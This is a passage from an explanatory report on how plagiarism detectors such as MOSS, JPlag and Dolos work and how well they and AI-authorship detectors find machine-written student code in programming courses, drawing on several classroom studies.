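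The best known of these are MOSS, a free internet service dating from 1994, and JPlag, which researchers in Karlsruhe, Germany, began in 1996 and which now runs on the lecturer's own computer. Novak, Joy and Kermek (2019), in *Source-code Similarity Detection and Detection Tools Used in Academia*, reviewed 150 papers from before September 2016. Of those papers, 43 used, compared or developed JPlag and 38 did the same with MOSS. No other tool appeared in more than nine. Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Same Same But Different*, still name both among the most widely used detectors in practice.

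### How MOSS selects fingerprints

MOSS looks for passages that two programs share, even if the rest of their code differs. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes the method and illustrates it with the song lyric "A do run run run, a do run run".

MOSS first normalises the text by removing differences that should not count. In ordinary prose, this means deleting spaces and punctuation and making every letter lowercase, so "A do run run run, a do run run" becomes `adorunrunrunadorunrun`. In a program, normalising can also replace every variable name with the same letter.

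It then takes every run of k consecutive characters, known as a k-gram. With k = 5, the first three are `adoru`, `dorun` and `orunr`. The runs overlap, so the 21 letters contain 17 of them.

MOSS turns each run into a number, its hash. Identical runs always have the same hash, and different runs almost never do, so the software can compare numbers instead of text. It can also calculate each hash quickly from the one before. Suppose the characters were the digits 3, 1, 4, 1 and k were 3. The first hash could simply be 314. To get the next, MOSS would drop the leading 3, multiply by 10 and add the new digit:

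(314 − 3 × 100) × 10 + 1 = 141

Real text needs a larger base than 10, but the arithmetic is the same. The saving matters because a long file contains nearly as many runs as characters.

Storing every hash would take more space than the programs themselves, so MOSS keeps only some of them as the program's fingerprints. It has to keep the same hashes from a passage wherever the passage appears. Keeping every tenth hash would fail because one extra character at the top of a file moves all the hashes after it along by one place. An older method kept only hashes divisible by some number, such as 50, which does not depend on position but can leave long gaps. When Schleimer and colleagues tried it on 500,000 web pages, one stretch of nearly 30,000 characters had no fingerprint, so a copied passage inside it would have gone unnoticed.

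Winnowing, the method MOSS uses, avoids such gaps. It slides a window along the sequence of hashes and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. Schleimer and colleagues give the 17 runs in the song line made-up hashes that begin 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17, 98, 8. With windows of four hashes, the selection starts like this:

| Window | Hashes in the window | Hash kept |
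|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77, 74, 42, 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 74, 42, 17, 98 | The same 17 |
| 3 | 42, 17, 98, 50 | The same 17 |
| 4 | 17, 98, 50, 17 | The later 17 |
| 5 | 98, 50, 17, 98 | The later 17 again |
| 6 | 50, 17, 98, 8 | 8 |

Neighbouring windows often share their smallest hash, so the method keeps few hashes. The whole line has 14 windows but only five fingerprints. MOSS handles ties slightly differently. It keeps the hash selected in the previous window where it can, because otherwise a long row of identical characters would produce a new fingerprint at every step.

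### What the method guarantees

Winnowing is certain to find any shared run of at least t characters, measured after normalising, if the window size is

w = t − k + 1

For k = 5 and t = 8, w is 4, because a shared passage of eight characters contains four runs of five characters, and their hashes fill one window. That window is identical in both programs, and the choice of hash depends only on what is in the window, so MOSS keeps the same hash from both and finds the match. It ignores shared passages shorter than five characters, and may or may not find those of five to seven.

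The guarantee has a cost in storage, which Schleimer and colleagues measure as density, the expected share of hashes that the method keeps. For long sequences of random hashes, the density is

d = 2 ÷ (w + 1)

To see why, compare a window with the one just before it. Together they cover w + 1 hashes, and the smallest of these is equally likely to be in any position. If it is anywhere between the two ends, both windows contain it and the second adds nothing. The second window adds a fingerprint only if the smallest hash is in one of two of the w + 1 positions, either at the far left, which only the first window covers, or at the far right, which only the second covers.

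With w = 4 the density is 0.4, so MOSS would keep about 40% of the hashes. The song line yields 5 out of 17, or 29%, but it is very short and its hashes repeat. For the web pages, with a window of 100, the formula gives a density of 1.98%, and the measured density was 1.99%. Schleimer and colleagues also proved that no method that chooses hashes using only the contents of each window can have a density below 1.5 ÷ (w + 1), so such methods have limited room for improvement.

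After selecting the fingerprints, MOSS builds an index of where each one occurs. It looks up every program's fingerprints in the index, groups the matches by pair of programs and ranks the pairs by how many fingerprints they share. Where several neighbouring fingerprints match in the same order, MOSS joins them into one longer passage and highlights it in both programs. If lecturers submit their starter code, MOSS discards any match with it.

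The guarantee concerns shared text, and whether that text is evidence of copying depends on k. If k is too small, MOSS reports common phrases that any programmer might write. Schleimer and colleagues found a sharp threshold for k for each type of document. Most matches above it seemed to result from copying, while many just below it were obviously coincidental. They judged this by looking through sample results and acknowledge that they ran no formal experiment.

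### How JPlag calculates its score

JPlag translates programs into tokens before comparing them. In the original version for Java, the tokens marked features such as the start of a method (a named routine), a variable definition, an assignment or the end of a loop. The translation drops spacing, comments and all names. By default it also drops the contents of expressions, so it records that a line assigns a value but not how the program calculates it.

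The table shows two invented methods that add up a list of marks. The second is the first with every name changed.

| First program | Second program | Tokens for both |
|---|---|---|
| `int total(int[] marks) {` | `int addUp(int[] scores) {` | variable definition, begin method |
| `int sum = 0;` | `int result = 0;` | variable definition, assign |
| `int i = 0;` | `int pos = 0;` | variable definition, assign |
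| `while (i < marks.length) {` | `while (pos < scores.length) {` | begin while |
| `sum = sum + marks[i];` | `result = result + scores[pos];` | assign |
| `i = i + 1;` | `pos = pos + 1;` | assign |
| `}` | `}` | end while |
| `return sum;` | `return result;` | return |
| `}` | `}` | end method |

Both programs produce the same 12 tokens in the same order, because no token depends on a name. But two students who had never met could easily write these programs. JPlag's translation into tokens ignores names, but it also removes some real differences. A method that multiplied the marks instead of adding them would produce the same tokens, since it would differ only in its starting value of 1 and its multiplication sign.

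JPlag then finds the longest run of tokens that occurs in both programs and marks it as a "tile". It repeats the search among the unmarked tokens, so that no token counts twice, and stops when no shared run reaches the minimum length, originally nine tokens. The tiles can appear in a different order in each program. This procedure, called greedy string tiling, can miss the best arrangement of tiles because it always takes the longest run available and never undoes a choice. Guaranteeing the best arrangement would take too long.

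The similarity score is the share of all tokens that the tiles cover:

similarity = 2 × matched tokens ÷ (tokens in the first program + tokens in the second)

Say one program has 200 tokens and the other has 180, and JPlag finds tiles of 50, 30 and 15 tokens. A further shared run of eight tokens is too short to count. The tiles cover 95 tokens in each program, so the score is 2 × 95 ÷ 380 = 0.5.

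A single similarity score can be low even when one program contains all of another. If a program of 60 tokens appears in full inside one of 540, the score is only 2 × 60 ÷ 600 = 0.2. JPlag's *7. Report Viewer*, a guide to the current software, describes a display that also gives the matched percentage for each program. In this example those would be 100% and 11%, so the pair would be worth checking.

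The minimum length in JPlag works much like k in MOSS. Prechelt and colleagues tried values from 3 to 40 and found that low values produced chance matches while high ones missed copied passages. They concluded that any fixed value is a compromise, though moderate changes did little harm. Current versions of JPlag have a different default for each programming language, which lecturers can change.

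### Comparing syntax trees

Some detectors start from a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program fit inside one another. For `sum = sum + marks[i]`, the tree has an assignment at the top, with the variable on one branch and the addition on the other. The tree records some of the detail inside expressions that JPlag's original default tokens left out. Of the 120 papers in Novak and colleagues' review that presented a new tool or algorithm, 24 used trees.

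Dolos, a free detector from Ghent University, builds a tree for each program, masks names, comments and the contents of text strings, and writes the tree out as a sequence (Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues, 2024, *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos*). It then hashes runs of that sequence and, like MOSS, keeps the smallest hash in each window. Because the comparison does not depend on the programming language, the developers can support a new language by adding software that builds its trees.

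### From a ranked list to a suspected case

Lecturers usually begin with an overview of the whole class. JPlag shows a chart of how many pairs fall into each range of scores, above a table of pairs that staff can sort by score. Clicking on a pair opens the two programs side by side, with matching passages in the same colour. Prechelt and colleagues expected the chart to show one range of scores where pairs were clearly copied and another where they clearly were not, so staff would only have to check the pairs in between by hand.

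A similarity score means little unless it is compared with scores from the rest of the class. Novak and colleagues quote a definition of suspect documents as those "much more similar than the average similarity between documents". Prechelt and colleagues tested one set of 32 plagiarism-free student programs in which no pair scored above 27%. A score of 60% would have stood out in that set, but it might be unremarkable in an exercise where everyone completes the same short template and the lecturer has forgotten to exclude the template from the comparison.

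Scores from different detectors are not interchangeable. MOSS generally gave the same programs lower scores than JPlag did, even after Prechelt and colleagues converted its results to JPlag's formula. When they compared the two using fixed cutoffs, they set JPlag's at 50% and MOSS's at 30%. A department with a rule such as "investigate everything above 50%" would need to revise it if it changed detectors.

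Dolos suggests a cutoff for each assignment. It takes each program's similarity score with its closest match and assumes that these scores form two groups, with independent work in the lower half of the scale and copied work near the top. The suggested cutoff is roughly where the groups meet, and staff can change it.

Groups of students who share code are hard to spot in a list of pairs. If ten students share one program, they produce 45 pairs, which may be scattered through the list. Dolos and JPlag can display these students as a cluster. Dolos also arranges a cluster by submission time, which can help staff trace how the code spread. The order is only a clue, because a student who lends a program to a friend may submit it after the friend does.

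### Why the makers say a score is not proof

*A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, the MOSS web page, describes the tool's scores as "certainly not a proof of plagiarism" and calls relying on them alone a misuse of the service. The software cannot determine why two programs are alike, so someone has to read the code. The case for plagiarism should then hold up whether a person or a program first noticed the resemblance. Maisch and colleagues, who work on JPlag, also leave the decision to people.

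JPlag and Dolos discard evidence that matters to a plagiarism charge. Both ignore comments, which is where Cosma and Joy advise students to cite borrowed code. A student who credits her source in full therefore gets the same score as one who hides it. An instructor also can't tell from the score which of two students copied the other, or whether both used an example from a lecture.

The designers also expected people to check the results. When Prechelt and colleagues compared settings for JPlag, they gave missed cases three times the weight of false alarms, because a false alarm "merely" made more work for the person making the final judgement. That weighting is sensible for a tool that lists programs for a person to review, but it would be a poor choice for a tool that decided cases, because an innocent student would then suffer for a false alarm.

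A copy detector's results on short programs often need checking by hand. Prechelt and colleagues tested JPlag on 60 student programs that averaged 43 lines, written for an exercise that left little room for variation. At a similarity cutoff of 50%, JPlag flagged 11 pairs, but a careful manual comparison had classed only four of them as plagiarism. JPlag also missed two pairs that the manual comparison had classed as plagiarism. Even for these six pairs, Prechelt and colleagues thought the students had probably finished their programs separately, though they could not be sure with so little code. JPlag made no errors at the same cutoff on their three other sets of student programs, which were longer.

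Schleimer and colleagues write that "false positives (hash collisions) have never been reported" for MOSS. A hash collision occurs when two different passages happen to produce the same number. The statement therefore means that MOSS does not report matches that are not there, but it may still have flagged two innocent students whose programs really did match.

### Four assumptions about copying

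Copy detection relies on assumptions that usually held when students copied from each other. The first is that **a source exists**. A classmate's file, last year's solution or a textbook example existed before the student copied it. A model usually writes its program when the student asks for it, so there may be no earlier version for a detector to find. Lancaster and Clarke noticed a similar problem with programs that freelancers wrote to order. A source does exist when a model reproduces an existing program, as several models did in Ding and colleagues' tests.

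Copy detection also depends on **the source being in the comparison set**, the programs that the lecturer gives the software. According to the JPlag project's wiki, the tool "does not compare to the internet", and comparing students' solutions with each other is usually sufficient. Rusch (2022), in *Detecting Source Code Plagiarism From Online Software Repositories*, found that most research and tools focused on students who worked together and that few dealt with code from the internet. This focus made sense when the most likely source was another student, because classmates' submissions are all in the set and lecturers can add those from earlier years.

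A model's answer is normally in the student's chat history or code editor, where the lecturer cannot see it. It enters the set of programs being compared only when somebody submits it, and if only one student does so, there is nothing for it to match. A lecturer could ask a model to solve the assignment and add the results to the set, but each result is only one of many programs the model might have written. A student's program could match one of these results because both use the standard solution, and the absence of a match would show very little.

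The third assumption is that **copying leaves shared structure**. A student who copies a classmate's file starts with all of its structure, so long runs of tokens are likely to match. But two students who give a model the same assignment may receive programs with different structures, because the model's output is partly random. One might get a single loop and the other a program divided into several short methods. If the programs' longest shared run is eight tokens, JPlag's original setting gives them a score of zero, even though the same model wrote both. A low score therefore cannot show that students wrote their own code.

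Finally, copy detection relies on the assumption that **independent work looks different**. In a long program, each student makes hundreds of small choices, and two people are unlikely to make nearly all of them alike. The assumption was already weak for short exercises, and models could weaken it further if they tend to give the same standard answer to the same question. Two students who have never spoken could each ask a model for help and submit almost identical programs, and a student who wrote the standard solution unaided could match them both. The detector would correctly report the similarity, but a lecturer would be wrong to conclude that the students had colluded.

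Suppose 60 students in a class of 200 submit AI-generated programs that closely resemble one another. Those programs form 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 similar pairs. By default, JPlag's report includes the 2,500 highest-scoring pairs, so pairs of generated programs could fill most of it. Two students who had copied from each other would then be hard to find.

If 150 students did the same, they would form 11,175 of the 19,900 pairs, or 56%. Any method that relies on the typical pair being honest would then be unreliable. Some of the automatic cutoffs that Prechelt and colleagues tested start from the median score, on the assumption that far fewer than half of all pairs involve plagiarism. One sets the cutoff halfway between the median and 100%. If the median were 70%, the cutoff would be 85%, and generated programs that matched each other at 80% would not be flagged.

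## What copy detectors find in machine-written code

If students have switched from copying classmates to using AI, copy detectors should find fewer identical programs in a class than they used to. In *The Clash of Codes*, Zuzarte-Reis, Tajdini and Verano Merino (2026) looked for this change in an introductory Python course at a Dutch university. They compared the 2022 class, which took the course two months before ChatGPT came out, with the 2024 class, which had easy access to AI. Both classes had the same instructor and did the same three assignments alone at home, for 10% of the final grade.

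The final set contained 1,614 submissions. For each one, Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues recorded the highest JPlag score against any other submission to the same assignment in the same year. A score of 1 means all the tokens match, although names and comments may differ.

| Assignment | Submissions, 2022 and 2024 | Median highest score, 2022 | Median highest score, 2024 | Identical match, 2022 | Identical match, 2024 |
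|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic arithmetic | 303 and 333 | 0.947 | 1.000 | 48.18% | 51.95% |
| 2. Functions, dictionaries and files | 254 and 306 | 1.000 | 0.439 | 61.42% | 1.31% |
| 3. Object-oriented programming | 143 and 275 | 0.416 | 0.692 | 0% | 1.45% |

In Assignment 1, about half of the programs had an identical match in both years. Exercises in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division leave little room for variation, so this does not mean that half the class copied.

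On assignment 2, the number of programs with an identical match fell from 156 in 2022 to 4 in 2024. Students had many more choices to make in these programs, so most of the 2022 matches probably came from copying a classmate or some other shared source. The number fell even though the 2024 class was larger, which gave each student more chances to match somebody.

On assignment 3, the programs became more alike without becoming identical. Similar answers from the same model would produce this pattern, but differences between the two samples could also contribute. A student's highest similarity score tends to rise with the number of programs compared, and that number nearly doubled. JPlag's minimum length excluded 54 of the 197 programs from 2022 but only 5 from 2024, so the two sets may not represent their classes equally well. The researchers also could not remove students who had repeated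 the course, because file names were inconsistent.

### Less copying, but little resemblance to AI

In March 2025, Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 solve the same assignments. They compared each student's 2024 program with both models' solutions and kept the higher similarity score. The median was 0.643 on assignment 1, 0.190 on assignment 2 and 0.507 on assignment 3. Copying fell most on assignment 2, where students' programs looked least like the AI solutions.

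This complicates the simplest explanation, that students who would once have copied a classmate now hand in a model's answer. Students may have used AI but received solutions unlike these two, since assignment 2 allowed many designs and the models had changed since the course. Some may have kept sharing programs but had a model rewrite them first. When Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, had GPT-4 rewrite student programs, the median similarity to the originals ranged from 0.20 to 0.67, depending on the assignment. AI may also have had little to do with the change, for example if a finished solution circulated in 2022 but not in 2024.

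The Dutch data cannot settle this question, because Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues did not measure AI use. They make no causal claims, but they summarise their results as a move from students copying each other towards students converging on AI solutions. That summary fits assignment 3 better than assignment 2.

Even on assignment 3, a median of 0.507 is hard to interpret without a comparison group. The researchers left the 2022 programs out of this comparison because students wrote them before ChatGPT existed, but that would also have made them a good control. If they had also scored around 0.5 against the AI solutions, the resemblance would come from the task and not from AI use. Assignment 1 shows how much the task can matter. A quarter of its programs scored 0 against both AI solutions and a tenth scored 1, probably because very short programs have few passages that can match.

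Python could not read 15.75% of the assignment 2 programs from 2022 and 10.78% of those from 2024, a difference that was not statistically significant. Models rarely make errors that basic, so the share would probably have fallen further if most of the class had pasted in generated programs.

### From homework sites to ChatGPT

An earlier American study has better evidence on where students got their answers. In *Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI*, Chen, Lewis and colleagues (2024) examined homework by 983 students in an introductory Python course for non-technical majors. The course had 550 of these students in autumn 2022 and 433 in spring 2023, just after ChatGPT became popular. Some of the spring students finished very quickly. One read a question and produced a seven-line program in 17 seconds.

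Chen and colleagues used similarity in the opposite way from a copy detector. They measured how far each correct program was from the rest of the class, then read the ones that differed most. This led them to four markers of suspected plagiarism:

- Python features that the course had not taught;
- comments, which the course did not ask for;
- print statements that the question did not require;
- code outside the function that students had to write, usually to test it.

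A script then searched for these markers in each student's first correct answer to each question. Marked answers became modestly more common in spring 2023, and the mix of markers changed. Unnecessary print statements and test code became rarer, while comments became more common. The researchers collected answers from ChatGPT and from homework sites such as Chegg and CourseHero, and found that ChatGPT's had less unnecessary print and test code and more comments. They concluded that students had largely moved from the sites to ChatGPT. The marker for untaught features is weaker evidence for this conclusion, because it became more common among students but was about equally common in both sets of collected answers.

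The move from Chegg to ChatGPT affects copy detection even if the amount of cheating changes little. Two students who copy the same answer from Chegg hand in matching programs, but two who ask ChatGPT may not. The move seemed to matter less for learning. In both terms, students with more marked homework did worse on the final exam than their first exam predicted, and the size of the loss did not differ significantly between terms.

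The markers caught about 85% of the answers the researchers had collected from the sites and ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues also estimated that about 10% of marked homework answers were honest work, because the markers appeared about ten times as often in homework as in supervised exams. They call this a false positive rate, but that term usually means the share of honest answers that are marked, which was probably much lower. They still warn against using the markers to judge individual students, who could ask a model to avoid them.

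A program that doesn't match any other student's code can still stand out because its style differs from the rest of the class's. In *ChatGPT and Cheat Detection in CS1 Using a Program Autograding System* (2023), Vahid, Areizaga and Pang ran ChatGPT on 10 assignments as if it were 20 different students, and found that its programs tended to depart from the class's style. Vahid also worked for zyBooks, which makes the detection tool they tested.

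### How alike generated programs are

Programs from students who use the same model might still match one another. To measure how closely, Sağlam and Schmid gave GPT-4 the descriptions of three Java assignments and had it write 50 programs for each. They used JPlag to compare every pair of these programs, and every pair of programs that students had written for the same assignments.

| Assignment | Median score, pairs of student programs | Median score, pairs of GPT-4 programs | Score that the top quarter of GPT-4 pairs exceeded |
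|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a social network | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Finding a minimum spanning tree | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The GPT-4 programs were clearly more alike than the students' programs, but most pairs still had low scores. Maisch and colleagues also found that GPT-4's tic-tac-toe programs resembled one another more than human ones did. Their result adds little independent support, because the two papers share two authors and the same assignment. Sağlam and Schmid attribute the low scores to the randomness of AI output, while Maisch and colleagues suggest that the programs may be more alike than human ones because language models are inherently deterministic. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model can favor certain solutions and still vary its output.

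A lecturer may not notice generated programs even if their median similarity is higher. The tic-tac-toe set contained 626 student programs, which form 195,625 pairs. If only 1% of those pairs scored above 0.3, nearly 2,000 would rank ahead of a typical GPT-4 pair. Sağlam and Schmid had JPlag join neighbouring matches across short stretches of different code. This raised the difference between the two medians from 0.15 to 0.24 on the social network assignment but hardly changed it on the spanning tree assignment.

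Simpler tasks can produce much closer matches. Bashir (2025), in *Using pseudo-AI submissions for detecting AI-generated code*, had ChatGPT solve 28 beginners' problems in C, using 14 prompts, and used Dolos to compare the results. The median similarity among the generated programs averaged 0.65, compared with 0.39 among programs students wrote in 2016 and 2017. Dolos and JPlag scores are not interchangeable, but the contrast between them suggests that no single figure can describe how similar AI-generated programs are.

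These experiments leave out large projects. Coding agents can now build full projects, as they did for Ding and colleagues, so Maisch and colleagues' earlier view that AI-generated programs worked reliably only for small tasks is out of date. A larger program gives a model more opportunities to vary its design, but some of those agents reproduced much of an existing public project. If two students' agents reproduced the same project, their submissions would match both each other and the original.

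### Matching nobody, or matching the wrong people

The number of AI users in a class strongly affects what a copy detector finds. *Argus* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting AI use in student code, calls similarity-based methods largely ineffective because generated code may not look like any other submission. This is accurate when one student in a class uses a model, but less so when many do.

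Wang, Akins and colleagues (2023), in *Student Mastery or AI Deception?*, tested MOSS and JPlag on sets of 100 answers to questions from two introductory courses, varying the share written by ChatGPT from 5% to 50%. They counted a program as detected if its closest match was a known ChatGPT program and the score exceeded 0.7 in MOSS or 0.9 in JPlag. Detection was weak when 5% of the answers came from ChatGPT and much better when half did.

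A student who submits AI-generated code is more likely to match a classmate when more of the class also uses AI. Suppose any two generated programs have a 5% chance of matching closely, independently of other pairs. A student who is the only AI user has no other generated program to match. With four other users, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With 49 others, it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁹, or about 92%.

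Unlike Wang and colleagues, a lecturer doesn't know which programs ChatGPT wrote. She sees only that two students have similar code, which could also be a result of collusion. Suppose 20 students in a class of 200 had used GPT-4 for the spanning tree assignment. If their programs resembled those in Sağlam and Schmid's study, about 48 of the 190 pairs they form would score above 0.52, while at least half of the pairs of student-written programs would score 0. Software that displays clusters of similar programs could easily make the AI users look as if they had shared code.

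A collusion charge against them would be false, whether or not the assignment allowed AI. Where AI is allowed, instructors could also miss real collusion, because two students who copied from each other could explain the match by saying that they had used the same model.

Such cases are likely to become more common as AI use spreads. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* cites research in which at least 75% of second-year computer science students used generative AI for homework help. Many may have asked only for explanations, and they may have used different models, so the share who would hand in matching programs could be lower.

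### Adding AI-written solutions to the comparison

The simplest remedy is for the lecturer to have one or more models solve the assignment and add their solutions to the students' submissions, as Maisch and colleagues recommend. Even if only one student in the class used AI, the detector could then match that student's code to one of these solutions. Maisch and colleagues still say that copy detectors are not ideal for finding AI-generated code.

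Bashir tested the idea with 43 students in an introductory course. For each of two assignments, the students submitted one program of their own and one generated with AI. They could earn bonus marks if the generated program looked unlike the references, so they had a reason to make detection difficult. On the first assignment, the students' own programs had a maximum similarity of 0.25 to the references, compared with 0.87 for the generated programs. Bashir reports an overall accuracy of more than 96%.

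This is encouraging for beginners' assignments, but the test favoured the method. Most of the prompts that led to close matches asked for correct C code for the assignment, much like the prompt used to generate the main reference. The students also knew that their AI use would not count as misconduct, so they may have behaved differently from someone trying to hide it.

Bashir would also give students the references with the assignment, to discourage them from submitting something similar. This seems unwise for homework meant as practice, because it gives everyone several possible answers. An honest student who reads them may also write a similar program unintentionally. Lecturers can check submissions against references without publishing them.

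References work best when an assignment is long enough for students' programs to differ but simple enough for models to produce similar solutions. In Bashir's data, students' own programs resembled the references much more closely on tasks that took 15 lines or fewer, so a match on such a task is weak evidence of where the code came from. Bashir did not test large programs but expects AI solutions to them to vary more. AI solutions to the Dutch course's second assignment may already have been too varied for references to work. The assignment's median of 0.190 could mean that few students used AI, or that two reference solutions represented only a small part of what models could produce.

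More references would cover more of the possible programs. Bashir found that the 14 prompts produced only five distinct groups of programs, and argues that one reference from each group is enough. But all the references came from ChatGPT, and different instructions could still produce something new. When Bashir asked for more unusual versions, their highest similarity to the references fell to an average of 0.42. Further processing with AI raised the average to 0.90, but a lecturer would have to suspect a program before taking that step.

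Wang and colleagues add that matching becomes harder when students use different models, prompt them differently or edit the results, and when complex questions have more possible answers. References also go out of date, since a set saved one year may come from a model that few students use the next. Chen and colleagues noted that ChatGPT 3.5 changed at least twice during 2023, so the answers they collected may have differed from those their students had received.

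Every added reference also gives honest students another chance to match one by accident. Suppose an honest program has a 0.2% chance of closely matching any one reference, independently of the others. With five references, about 1% of honest students would match at least one. If the lecturer used five references from each of six models, the share would rise to about 6%, or roughly 9 of 150 honest students. The true increase would probably be smaller because references tend to resemble one another, but adding references never reduces the number of accidental matches.

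Lecturers who have submissions to the same assignment from before ChatGPT can estimate this risk by comparing them with the references. If many of the old programs match closely, similar matches this year are weak evidence of AI use. Bashir made this comparison with programs from 2016 and 2017, and their median similarity to the references averaged only 0.11. Lecturers can't do this for a new assignment, because it has no earlier submissions.

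References can also help a lecturer investigate suspected collusion. If two students' programs match each other and both match an AI solution in the same passages, they may have used the same model or independently written a standard answer. If they share an unusual mistake that none of the AI solutions contains, direct copying becomes more likely. Even then, one student may have generated the program with AI and sent it to the other, which would be both collusion and AI use.

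## Detectors that look for machine authorship

Unlike a copy detector, an AI-code detector examines one program on its own and returns a score, often a percentage, for how likely it is that a model wrote it. *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Code in a CS1 Course* (Hoq, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents such a detector and acknowledges that it produces no evidence to show an accused student. The score also doesn't show how the student used AI, a limitation that Brown University's *AI detection and limitations* warns of in detectors for writing. Testing the same text twice can also give different results.

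Someone has to choose the score at which a detector flags a program. A lower threshold catches more AI-generated code but also wrongly flags more students. Cuellar Argotty (2025), in *AI-Generated code detection*, tested seven widely used detectors on first-semester Python programs. Some did well at avoiding false accusations and others at catching AI, but none did both consistently, and their results got much worse after simple changes to the code.

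### Measuring how predictable a program is

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. It can also calculate how probable each token in a finished program was. Since code written by models tends to consist of high-probability tokens, one family of detectors flags code that is unusually predictable.

The standard measure is perplexity. If a program has N tokens, and the model gives them the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, each time having read only the tokens before, then

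perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The line `count = 0;` has four tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 16, which is 2. A student who writes `bananas = 0;` instead might lower the first probability to 1/64, which makes the product 1/256 and the perplexity 4. A detector with its threshold at 3 would attribute the first line to a machine and the second to a person, even though a careful student would choose the name `count`.

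Other detectors use the same probabilities differently. GLTR checks how high each token ranks among the model's predictions. DetectGPT makes small changes to the text and measures how much less probable it becomes, on the theory that a model's wording is close to the most probable version.

Pan, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code*, tested these two and three other general-purpose detectors on 5,069 Python problems. Each problem came with a human solution from a public website, and ChatGPT wrote another. These are the results when ChatGPT received the problems without any attempt at disguise:

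| Detector | AI-generated programs flagged | Human programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2 Detector | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| GLTR | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 72.4% |
| Sapling | 73.3% | 52.2% |

The first four flagged human and AI-generated programs at nearly the same rate, so a flag was almost no evidence of machine authorship. Sapling did better but flagged more than half of the human-written programs. Incidental details could change the results greatly. For example, GLTR's accuracy rose from 50% to 77% when ChatGPT also wrote tests for its code. *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* also found that existing tools all performed poorly on code.

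Those results are from an earlier generation of models, but predictability has not become a better sign of machine authorship since. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, had one model summarise human-written files and had others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, write new programs from the summaries. They also had models rewrite, complete or edit existing files. They then set each of six predictability scores to flag 1% of the human files. On average, each score caught less than 1% of the files that involved AI, which is no better than picking files at random. Xu and colleagues conclude that the assumption behind the method, that machine code is more predictable than human code, fails when the model works from a specification. A model is also working from a specification when a student pastes in an assignment.

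### Why code is harder than prose

Detectors do better on prose than on code. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, had very low false positive rates on application essays that predated ChatGPT. The rates rose when the researchers also counted essays labelled "mixed". GPTZero has done much worse on code, both in 2024 and since. *Can we tell when AI wrote that code?*, from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, describes a later test in which GPTZero caught only about 10% of AI-generated code that was meant to pass as human-written.

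One reason is what the software learned from. Bashir notes that tools such as GPTZero train mainly on natural language. More training on code would help, but it would not remove four other difficulties:

- **Fixed syntax.** The semicolon in `count = 0;` had a probability of 1 because the language requires it. Every programmer types it, so it reveals nothing about who did.
- **Few valid solutions.** If a student and a model both write the standard solution, no detector can tell the identical texts apart. Xu and colleagues' data contained some pairs like this, with the same code on both the human and the machine side.
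- **Short programs.** An average over thousands of words is fairly stable. In a program of 40 tokens, one odd variable name can move it a long way.
- **Automatic formatting.** Many editors rearrange spacing and line breaks, which erases some of a programmer's personal habits.

Formatting seems to matter least of the four. When Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on spacing alone, it ranked an AI-written file above a human one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

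### Classifiers trained on labelled programs

A researcher can collect programs known to be written by people or by machines and use software to find what distinguishes the two groups, rather than assuming that machine code is predictable. The researcher trains the software on most of the programs and tests whether it can classify the rest.

Hoq and colleagues tested whether four classifiers could distinguish student code from ChatGPT's on ten short Java problems from an introductory course. They used 3,162 correct student programs, from a spring 2019 dataset, and 3,000 correct ChatGPT programs. The classifiers reached accuracies of 90% to 95%. On one problem, much of the difference was that ChatGPT used the ternary operator, a compact way of choosing between two values, where students typically wrote nested if-else statements. A follow-up, *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Code Submissions in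 a CS1 Course Using Machine Learning Models* (2024), again reported accuracy above 90%.

Two more recent detectors did at least as well on their own courses. *Detecting AI Generated Code in Introductory Programming Courses* (Ramachandra, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of C++ submissions and an equal number of AI solutions to the same tasks. It reports high precision (most flags were right) and high recall (the detector caught most of the AI code). *LLM-Based Explainable Detection of LLM-Generated Code in Python Programming Courses* (Baek, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2026) reports over 99% accuracy at the University of Tokyo. Its detector flagged almost no past submissions from 2022 but over 40% of those from 2024. Few students could have been using these models in 2022, so the low figure for that year suggests that the detector rarely flags human-written code in that course.

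Xu and colleagues combined training with probabilities. They took a small code-writing model and made two versions, one with further training on machine-written files and one with further training on human-written files. Each token then gets the score

score = log(probability under the machine version ÷ probability under the human version)

and the detector averages the scores over the file. Suppose the machine version gives `count` a probability of 1/4 and the human version gives it 1/8. The ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive, which points towards a machine. A compulsory semicolon has a probability of about 1 under both versions, so it scores zero. Dividing one probability by the other removes the effect of how predictable the token was in the first place, which is what misled the perplexity methods. With the threshold again set to flag 1% of human files, this detector caught 47% of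 the files that involved AI.

Much of that success depended on comments. When Xu and colleagues removed them, the detection rate fell from 47% to 21%, and with only the code tokens left it was about 6%. The detector was relying partly on the English text in the comments, which a student can delete in seconds.

### Why high scores in one course may not carry over

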